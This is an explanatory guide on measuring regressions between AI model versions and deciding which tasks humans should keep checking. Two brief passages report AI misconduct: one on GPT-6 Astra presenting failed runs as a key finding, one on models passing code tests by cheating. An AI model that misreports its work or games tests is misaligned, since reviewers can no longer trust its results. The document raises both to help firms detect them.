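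In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its abilities stay the same. The first version of the paper they were criticising had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always said "prime" would have got full marks. They added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, which they took to mean that it had never really been able to do the task.

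The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the paper, which answers part of the criticism by making half of the 1,000 numbers composite. Narayanan and Kapoor's composites were also harder, because they had excluded numbers with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most such numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model could probably spot these easy composites and guessed on the rest. The June model called almost everything composite, which scores about 50% on a balanced set. Neither result shows that the June model had lost an ability, since a different prompt might have got it to work through the steps again.

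The coding test had a similar flaw. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add text around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted such answers as failures because the whole output would not run. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. They also acknowledged that a change in behaviour can break a working product just as a lost ability can. In a July 20, 2023 statement quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI conceded that performance on some tasks might get worse even as most measures improved.

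This distinction affects whether work has to be reassigned. If a model has started to put a greeting before the data that a program needs, somebody can change the prompt or the program, and everyone keeps the same job. If the model can no longer extract the data under any prompt the firm tries, a person may have to take over that step again. A firm should therefore try a few other prompts on the failing cases before it moves any work, and have people check the output in the meantime.

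## Measuring what the new model gained and lost

Suppose the imaginary insurer runs an item-level test, giving a new model the same 200 closed claims it gave the old one. The old model checked cover correctly on 186 of them. The new model gets 190 right, and all ten of its errors involve deadlines.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 178 | 8 |
| Old model wrong | 12 | 2 |

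The eight claims at the top right are negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as their share of all cases:

negative flip rate = cases only the old model got right ÷ all cases = 8 ÷ 200 = 4%

Backward compatibility is the degree to which a new model still gets right what the old one got right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea because an update can clash with what users have learned about a model. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, calculate it like this:

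compatibility score = cases both models got right ÷ cases the old model got right = 178 ÷ 186 = 95.7%

Anyone who knows the old model's accuracy, here 93%, can convert one number into the other:

compatibility score = 1 − (negative flip rate ÷ old model's accuracy) = 1 − (0.04 ÷ 0.93) = 95.7%

Some researchers divide the negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right and still call the result the negative flip rate. For the insurer, that gives 4.3% instead of 4%. The gap is much wider when the old model was often wrong, so it's worth checking which version a paper uses.

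The new model's accuracy is two points higher because it gained 12 claims (6%) and lost eight (4%). The average doesn't show that the errors have moved from endorsements, which handlers read closely, to deadlines. Srivastava and colleagues' second score, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, can help detect such a shift. Here it is two out of ten, so most of the errors are new to the handlers.

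Software can depend on a model's behavior in the same way. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a finance department that catches fake receipts with a list of spoofed company names, such as "G00gle llc." spelled with zeros. A new text-reading model is more accurate overall but reads the zeros as letters, so the names no longer match the list and the fake receipts go through.

Negative flips can occur even when the model's design stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks that differed only in the random numbers they started training from. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would produce about 5.2% negative flips without changing overall accuracy.

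### Why one run per case misleads

These formulas treat each case as simply right or wrong, but a model's answers can vary from run to run. Suppose a model gets a claim right 80% of the time. If the firm runs the same model on that claim twice, the first answer will be right and the second wrong 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), which looks like a negative flip even though nothing has changed. A single run can also miss a real loss. If the new model gets that claim right only half the time, comparing one run of each model will show a negative flip only 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5).

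*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how often this happens by asking two small open models, Llama 3 and its successor Llama 3.1, the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. To decide which changes were real, Cacioli used an index from clinical psychology that tests whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error. For these two models, a change counted as real if a question gained or lost at least two right answers out of ten.

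Cacioli compared the result with the usual method of running each question once with the randomness turned off. The single run missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it reported were not reliable. The abstract describes those 83 as 25% of the unchanged questions, but they are 25% of the reported changes and about 5% of the unchanged questions. Some of the disagreement between the methods may come from their different randomness settings rather than from luck.

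### Three upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, applied the same idea to commercial models, with many more runs. They studied the upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Between July 30 and August 13, 2026, they ran 900 public test items 50 times each on every model, changing only the model's name, and collected 135,000 answers. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions.

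For each item they used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if both models were equally good at that item. If the old model was right in 45 of 50 runs and the new one in 30 of 50, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 1,000.

Testing 500 items with a 5% cut-off for each could also make up to 25 look changed by luck alone. Xu and Wu therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Their method ranks the items by p-value, from strongest evidence to weakest, and gives each rank its own limit. With 500 items, the limit is 0.01% for the first, 0.1% for the tenth and 1% for the hundredth. The method finds the lowest-ranked item with a p-value below its limit and accepts that item and all those above it as changed, which keeps the expected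 share of false reports at 5% or less.

To count as reliable, a change also had to be at least 20 percentage points, or ten runs out of 50. As a final check, they shuffled each item's answers between the two models and reran the analysis, 1,000 times in all. For every combination of upgrade and test, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable change.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
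|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
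| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The largest gain came in mathematics, where the average rose from 45.7% with GPT-5.4 to 53.0% with GPT-5.5. Of the 100 problems, 17 got reliably better and six reliably worse. Another 59 stayed the same to within 20 points, and the evidence on the remaining 18 was inconclusive. Anyone who relied on GPT-5.4 for problems like those six would have got worse answers from a model that was seven points better on average. Six problems is a small number, though, and if the threshold rises from 20 points to 25, only three of them still count. (The abstract mentions the 7.3-point gain together with a figure of 8.3% for items that got worse, but the 8.3% comes from the instruction test.)

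On the instruction test, by contrast, the average score under strict scoring fell by 3.9 points when Sol replaced GPT-5.5, from 64.6% to 60.7%. The test also has a looser score, which repeats each check after tidying up superficial formatting, and by that score Sol lost only 0.04 points. Out of 15,000 answers, Sol had 585 fewer than GPT-5.5 that passed strict scoring and 581 more that failed only because of formatting.

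A firm can probably make up a loss like this by changing the prompt or the program that reads the output. The mathematics loss in the same upgrade was different, because Sol made no format errors there but gave 229 more wrong answers out of 5,000.

The table also shows why a firm should compare a new model with the one it uses now. In mathematics, Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 but better than GPT-5.4. Costs changed as well. Sol used 36% more tokens than GPT-5.5 on the instruction test, while GPT-5.5 used about half as many as GPT-5.4 on mathematics.

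Xu and Wu also checked what one run per item would have shown, by picking one of the 50 answers at random. Across all nine rows of the table, items got reliably worse 202 times. With a single run, 87 of these appeared as losses, 105 as no change and ten as gains. There were 175 apparent losses in total, and about half of them were not reliable losses.

The percentages in the table are probably higher than a firm would find in routine work. Xu and Wu screened 11 public tests and chose ones with many items that the models got right only some of the time, because other items can't show much change. They also collected all the answers from one model before starting on the next, so a temporary fault at OpenAI could have looked like a difference between models, and the shuffling would not have revealed it.

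### Predicting which cases will get worse

A firm could do much less testing if something in the model's output showed which cases an update had made worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a signal in five updates of small open models, plus a sixth in which the new model was much stronger than the old. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals came from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others came from comparing the two versions, such as how much less likely the old model would have been than the new one to write the new model's answer.

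On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence was the best predictor of negative flips. When a flip was paired with an answer that had stayed right, confidence was lower on the flip 82% to 85% of the time on the larger test. But that figure covers only questions the old model had answered correctly, and nobody knows which those are in live use. Across all questions it fell to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%, probably because confidence is also low on questions both models get wrong. On harder mathematics and on code, the comparisons between versions helped more often, but the best signal still varied from update to update, and combining several rarely beat the best one.

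Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe brought a clear net gain. It was 1.8 points, or about three problems in a test of 164. They had picked the signals after seeing the results. Most of the signals need word probabilities or internal data that closed models generally don't reveal, so a firm that rents a commercial model still has to run the cases and check the answers.

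### One prompt, many versions

Firms often keep a prompt when they change the model behind it. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested this in October 2026 on a task that many search teams have given to AI. The model grades how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3. They compared grades from successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama with those of human assessors, using two fixed prompts. One asks directly for a grade, and the other derives it from answers to a list of questions about the passage.

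Newer versions were not consistently better. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on 55.8% of the 2019 test set, and GPT-5 Mini on only 35.6%. With the list of questions, the same upgrade raised the score from 39.0% to 45.1%. The drop was clearly due largely to the prompt, but GPT-5 Mini scored below GPT-4o Mini's best result with both prompts.

The size of the loss depends on whether it is measured as a share of all grades or only of those the old model got right. The 28.0% loss that Yu and colleagues report for GPT-5 Mini under the direct prompt must be a share of all grades, which means the new model lost roughly half of what its predecessor had got right. They describe the figure as a share of the predecessor's correct grades, but correct grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% of the total, so that share must be at least 36%.

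The rate was much lower for some upgrades. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash it was 2.3% under the direct prompt, though part of that may be noise. Each Gemini Flash model's average score hardly moved across three runs, but individual grades can change even when the average doesn't.

They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash review both versions' reasoning on the grades that got worse within its own family. With the direct prompt, the most common fault was that the newer model focused too much on one keyword or side topic (31.3%). With the list of questions, 18.3% of the failures had sound reasoning followed by a score that contradicted it. A model's diagnosis of its own family deserves some suspicion, but a human check of 50 cases supported it. The insurer has only eight negative flips, so it can simply read them.

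### Building a test set from the firm's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the models by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The test was small, with 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

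The grader has to know the job, as one of the failures shows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A grader who checked only that the report had a finding would have passed it. Epoch removed a basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

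The insurer can start with a random sample of recent closed claims, so that each kind of claim appears about as often as it does in practice. It should then collect a second set of rare or expensive claims, such as those on policies with several endorsements, and report those results separately. If it mixed the two sets, it wouldn't know the error rate for either its normal workload or its difficult claims.

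Someone has to settle the right answer for each claim before seeing either model's answer. The decision in the file is a good starting point, but handlers make mistakes too, so a supervisor should review it whenever both models' answers differ from it. The graders shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. People should do most of the grading, because the Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed far too much of the newer models' work.

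The test has to use the firm's real prompts and harness, and the firm should save the old model's answers while it still has access to that model. The firm also needs to set aside some claims that it never uses to adjust prompts. If staff keep rewriting a prompt until the model gets all 200 test claims right, the results no longer show how well it will handle new claims.

### How many cases are enough

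A model that makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen cases might still have a true error rate above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 right answers in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or 4.9%. A higher rate would make such a run even less likely, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate limit, which is 3% for 100 cases.

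Each error raises the number of cases the firm needs.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 5% | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The firm has to choose the number of cases in advance, because the 95% no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough. The calculation also applies only to work like the sample. If 20 of the 300 claims have endorsements, a perfect score on them shows only that the error rate on endorsements is below about 14%. Scores on small groups can also change a lot between releases. On the four military science questions in Xu and Wu's data, average accuracy fell by 27.5 points with GPT-5.5 and then rose by 16 with Sol.

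The insurer can't conclude from these 200 claims that the new model is better at checking cover. The old model made 14 errors, so its true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The new model got 12 of those 14 claims right, but it got eight claims wrong that the old model had got right. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would turn up about half the time. The insurer has better evidence that the kind of error has changed, because all ten of the new model's errors involve deadlines, and that is enough reason to change what handlers look for.

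Whether to add cases or repeat runs depends on what the firm wants to know. To estimate how often the model fails in normal work, running 300 different claims once each is much better than running 30 claims ten times. To find out whether the new model is worse at one particular kind of claim, the firm has to run that kind repeatedly on both models. Three runs per model are too few, since luck alone would produce a difference as large as three right answers against three wrong ones about one time in ten. With five runs per model, the chance of a complete reversal by luck is below 1%. To limit the number of runs, the firm can run every case once, then repeat those whose results seem to have changed and all those where an error would be expensive.

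### What general scores leave open

Checking a published ranking takes less time than testing like this, but the model with the higher overall score can be worse at a particular kind of work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the best-known rankings, merges many benchmarks into a single number. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software firm that chose by overall score would have picked the weaker model for its purpose.

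The gap can be much larger on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated Epoch's test with newer models in November. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points less than Fable. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. These are one organisation's tasks, so another firm might find a different gap, or none.

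A higher score also doesn't show whether a model did the work or passed by cheating. That difference may matter more than either of Epoch's scores to a team that looks closely at code only when the automated tests fail. Such a team could add to its own test set a few tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and count how often each model passes them.

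## Deciding which tasks should move

The insurer can use test results to see how often the new model is wrong and on which claims, but they aren't enough to decide whether handlers should keep checking its work. A single check by one person is worth keeping only if it saves more than it costs.

### When a human check pays for itself

A check is worth keeping if:

error rate × detection rate × cost of an error > cost of the check

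The detection rate is the share of errors that the checker finds and corrects. Suppose the old model is wrong on 8% of cases, the detection rate is 70%, an uncaught error costs $200, and each check costs $6 in labor. A check then saves 0.08 × 0.7 × $200 = $11.20 on average, which is more than it costs. If the new model is wrong on only 2% of cases, a check saves $2.80 on average, and the firm loses $3.20 on each one. Even a checker who caught every error would save only $4 per check, which is still less than the $6 cost.

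But the errors may be concentrated in certain kinds of cases. Suppose policies with several endorsements make up a tenth of the cases and have an error rate of 12%. Checking one of them saves an average of $16.80. If the overall error rate is 2%, the other cases have an error rate of about 0.9%, and checking one of those saves about $1.24.

| Policy, per 1,000 cases | Cost of checks | Losses avoided | Net gain |
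|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | $6,000 | $2,800 | −$3,200 |
| Check only the risky tenth | $600 | $1,680 | $1,080 |
| Check nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With these costs, the break-even error rate is 4.3% ($6 ÷ $140), and the firm can compare the error rate for each kind of case with that figure. It could be confident that the true rate for risky claims is above 4.3% if it found 12 errors in 100 of them, but not if it found three in 25.

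The firm also has to recognise the risky cases in advance, which is easier with some models than with others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then focus their checks on the weak ones.

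### If people catch fewer errors as errors grow rare

The 70% describes how well people caught the old model's errors. People tend to miss more of the things they seldom see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways too, but a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* had a similar result. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a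 tenth, and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth.

Adding more checkers can increase errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A vote makes the wrong answer more likely when most people get a case wrong.

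Finding a wrong clause in a letter is a different task from finding a tumour. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study closer to office work, experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Errors were common in that test, so a detection rate of 70% may be optimistic even before errors become rare.

Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 8% to 5%. If the checker still catches 70% of errors, a check saves $7, which is more than its $6 cost. If the checker catches only 50%, a check saves $5 and is no longer worth the cost. Customers would also see no improvement from the better model, because 25 of the 50 errors in 1,000 cases would get past the checker, compared with 24 of 80 with the old model.

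Checking the risky tenth of cases is still worthwhile, because 12% of them contain errors and people need to catch only a quarter of those errors to justify the check. They may even catch more than before, because someone who checks only risky cases sees an error in about one case in eight, instead of one in 50.

As the AI improves, checkers can lose motivation as well as vigilance. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a checker who receives a bonus for each correct final answer and decides how hard to look. Looking hard changes the answer only when the AI is wrong, so if errors fall from 8% to 2%, a simple bonus has to be four times as large to justify the same effort. More sophisticated payment rules have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy. Yin and colleagues suggest deliberately making the AI wrong on a fixed share of cases and paying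 people for catching those errors, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how good the AI is. The model assumes that checkers care only about pay and effort. Many claims handlers care about more than that, but a conscientious handler with a long queue faces a similar choice.

Planted errors can also improve detection directly, if they resemble the errors the model actually makes. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls. Adding trials with a known target, followed by feedback, helped them find more of the rare real targets without more false alarms. When there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each had appeared in the added trials. An insurer that kept planting endorsement errors after the model had started making deadline errors instead would be training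 its handlers to look for the wrong errors.

### Chains of steps

The cost rule considers one task at a time, which can give the wrong answer when the output of one step feeds the next. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have the AI do it and review the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person reviewing only the last one. They call this a chain. If a review shows that the result is wrong, the person has the AI try again, so:

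expected time for a chain = time to request and review one attempt ÷ chance that every step in it succeeds

In an invented example, a job has three steps. A person can do each step by hand in ten minutes, or spend seven minutes requesting it from the AI and reviewing the result. The old model succeeds 95% of the time at the first and third steps and 30% at the second. The new model succeeds 65% of the time at the second step and performs the same at the other two.

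| Arrangement | Minutes with old model | Minutes with new model |
|---|---|---|
| Person does all three steps | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| AI does each step, with a review after each | 38.1 | 25.5 |
| AI does the first and third steps, person does the second | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| AI does all three, with one review at the end | 25.9 | 11.9 |

Considered alone, the second step should stay with the person even after the upgrade, because she can do it in ten minutes, while giving it to the AI would take 10.8 minutes of her time. But if the AI does it as part of a chain, she no longer has to review the first step or do the second. Improving this middle step therefore changes who does what throughout the job and cuts the total by half.

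The order of the steps also matters. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, half the steps in a job suit the AI perfectly and half hardly at all. If the job has ten steps, the best division of work takes 30 units of time when the two kinds of step alternate and 26 when the suitable steps are grouped together. After a release, a firm should therefore compare ways of dividing the whole job, which it can do in a spreadsheet if there are only a few steps.

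There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Demirer and colleagues combined data on the tasks in each occupation with records of AI use, and found that the steps done by AI tend to be next to one another. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. These findings are correlations, and they rely on a GPT model's ordering of the steps.

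The model's main weakness for this purpose is its assumption that the final reviewer always recognises a failure. In the invented example, the whole chain fails on 41% of attempts. If the reviewer catches only 70% of those failures, about 17% of the finished work is wrong, compared with about 3% when a person does the middle step correctly and reviews the other two separately. At $200 an error, the extra errors cost about $29 a case, probably far more than the time saved is worth. A long chain makes sense when somebody can tell from the end product that an early step went wrong.

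### What the checker chooses to do

A firm can assign a check without getting one. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to verify the result. If she delegates, the chance of success is:

chance the AI is right + (chance it is wrong × chance she notices × chance she then gets it right)

She weighs that chance against her own effort. In their model, she does the work by hand, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking. A small change in her skill or the AI's can make her switch abruptly from one to another.

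With their default numbers, a better AI can lead to worse work. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to her. Suppose that doing the task takes her one unit of effort and that she is so poor at spotting AI errors that she wouldn't check its work. Delegating would save her one unit but lose her 1.4 on average (10% of 14), so she does the task herself. Then a new model raises the AI's success rate to 70%. Delegating would now lose her only 0.7, so she delegates. The success rate on the task falls from 75% to 70%, and the firm is worse off because it has more at stake in each task than she does.

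The workers in the model are neither lazy nor overconfident. Those who are good at verification do better with AI, and rewarding visible verification leads more workers to verify. The model is theoretical, and Huang and colleagues use real data only to show how a firm could estimate its quantities. For one clinician reading chest X-rays, the clinician alone matched the experts on every finding in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI alone did so in 14. The clinician with AI did so in 15, and took about a third less time than when working alone. The two-case gap between the clinician's results with and without AI could easily be luck, but a firm that measured only time would have called this a success.

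### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people and AI working together with each working alone in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of many experiments. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, though many firms assume it must do better. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better, according to figures quoted in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025).

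Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. So more capable AI hasn't removed the loss, at least in published experiments. The review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably underrepresented, and people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

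The 2026 review found that AI helped people most when the AI was the stronger partner. This need not contradict the earlier review, because it compares the pair with the person alone. A weak chess player who takes a strong program's advice plays much better than she would alone, but she may still play worse than the program would without her. An insurer deciding whether a handler should make the final decision needs to know how well the AI does alone, which most of the experiments in the 2026 review didn't measure.

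*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) traces the result of pairing a person with an AI to how often each corrects the other's errors and how often each introduces new ones. If their shared answer stands whenever they agree, the pair beats the AI only if the person corrects the AI's errors more often than she replaces its right answers with wrong ones. The pair beats the person only if the AI's advice corrects more of her errors than it introduces. As a model improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers she could wrongly override. In seven clinical cases, clinicians also corrected the AI less when it was much better than they were, which the paper calls a dominance trap.

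The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. If reviewers like them made the final decision, and each objection made a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, they would improve the results only when the AI was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. The cost rule needs to account for the right answers that reviewers spoil. With a 2% error rate, a handler who spoils 1% of the right answers causes $1.96 of damage per case, which cancels most of the $2.80 that the check saves.

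People and AI can still work well together, but this evidence favours some ways of combining them over others. If a person and an AI each search for hazards, and either can raise the alarm, a hazard gets through only if both miss it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 60%. If their misses are unrelated, only 8% of hazards escape both. This works best when somebody can confirm an alarm with little effort. Giving people and AI different subtasks also looks better than having them share every decision. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the work was split this way, though they warn that this comparison was exploratory and doesn't establish a cause.

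### Moving a task changes the remaining work

All these calculations treat the rest of the job as fixed. Dekker and Woods (2002) dispute that assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title refers to the popular form of the Fitts list, "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that deciding who does what by comparing strengths cannot work, because automation changes how people do their jobs and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how people and machines can work together.

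At the insurer, a handler who writes a refusal letter has to work out why the firm is refusing the claim, and may notice that the refusal makes no sense. She may miss this if she only reads a letter the model wrote. Giving the writing to the model can therefore remove a check that the firm never listed as a task. Moving a task can also create new work. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats supervising AI agents as a job in itself, with practices such as monitoring an agent while it runs and auditing what it did.

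Defenders of allocation methods have replied that people's workload, trust and awareness of a situation can be measured, and that many experiments show how automation affects them. Some also defend the Fitts list as a rough but useful first approximation. The defenders' best evidence is that one important side effect of automation turned out to be predictable. In a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, described in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people's workload fell and routine performance improved as automation took over more of a task, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when they had to take over. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, in a later exchange, agree with another researcher that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators of complex systems really do.

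Dekker and Woods are right that the comparison is incomplete, but a firm still has to assign the task to a person or the AI. It can treat the calculation as a forecast. The detection rate and the time each check takes come from the old arrangement, so the firm should move a small share of the work first and measure both again before moving the rest.

### Reasons to keep a task with people

Some tasks should stay with people even if the model does them better, most clearly when the law requires it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. A better model can make this oversight harder. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) points out that reviewers can properly check the work only if the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs fits within their available time. The insurer's senior handler needs four minutes per file, so 100 files take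 her 400 minutes, nearly a full working day. If a faster model sends her 150, she has two minutes and 40 seconds for each. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average.

Customers and courts may also want a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. That person needs enough time and authority to refuse, or she becomes what Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame without real control. In the economic model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), making the firms that operate AI systems liable for harm can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the AI, and the best liability rule may change as the technology improves.

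A firm may also want people to keep a skill. If the model becomes unavailable, or a new version loses an ability, people have to do the work themselves, and research on automation suggests that they do it less well the more of it they have handed over. The insurer could have handlers assess a few claims a week without the model. Under the cost rule this time is wasted, so the insurer should budget for it as protection against these failures.

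Which tasks should move also depends on people's preferences. Afroogh and colleagues mention parents who read bedtime stories themselves and patients who value a nurse's presence even if a machine would diagnose them better. A customer whose house has flooded may want to talk to a person. The firm can find out by asking customers. Their preferences may change, but a new model's test scores won't change them.

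### The cost of moving too often

Reassigning work means paying for new prompts, procedures, training and tests, and people make mistakes while they learn. In the first example, checking only the risky tenth instead of everything improves the result by $4,280 per 1,000 cases. If the change costs $10,000, it pays for itself after about 2,300 cases. A firm with 500 cases a month would take nearly five months to reach that point, and another release may well have changed the error rates by then.

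Chains make this problem worse, because the best arrangement can change when a model has barely improved. In the three-step example, the full chain becomes the fastest option when the success rate on the second step rises from 31% to 32%. A firm that always followed the latest calculation would then reorganise three steps to save half a minute, and might have to reverse the change after the next release. The total cost that Demirer and colleagues minimise includes the time workers spend handing work to one another but not the cost of reorganising, so a firm has to add that itself.

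A firm can reasonably require that a change pay back its cost before the next likely release, and start with the parts that are easy to undo. For example, it could drop a check for a month before dismissing the people who did it, since dismissals are hard to reverse. If tests find negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) in work that nobody checks, the firm should put a person back on those cases at once, without applying the payback requirement, even if the next release may fix them.

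## Removing steps built for a weaker model

Suppose an early model at the imaginary insurer lost track of details in long policies. The firm had its software split each policy into sections and give them to the model one at a time, merge the answers with a second model call, and check for contradictions. If the next model can read a whole policy at once, the firm is paying for three steps it doesn't need. They may also make the results worse. An endorsement on the last page can change a clause on the second, and a model given only one section at a time can't connect the two.

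Steps built for a weaker model tend to stay because the workflow still runs with them, and the people who inherit it can't tell which steps make up for the old model's weakness and which are there to satisfy an auditor.

### Anthropic's application-building harness

The most detailed account of removing steps built for a weaker model is *Harness design for long-running application development*, which Anthropic published in March 2026. Rajasekaran, the author, built a harness in which Claude turns a request of about a sentence into a complete application. He treats every part of a harness as an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and expects many of these assumptions to go out of date.

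An earlier version of the harness used Sonnet 4.5, which began wrapping up its work too soon when it seemed to be nearing the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a handoff document describing the state of the work and the next steps. Sonnet 4.5 needed these context resets to do long tasks well, but they used extra tokens and made every run slower and more complicated. The problem had largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and relied on compaction.

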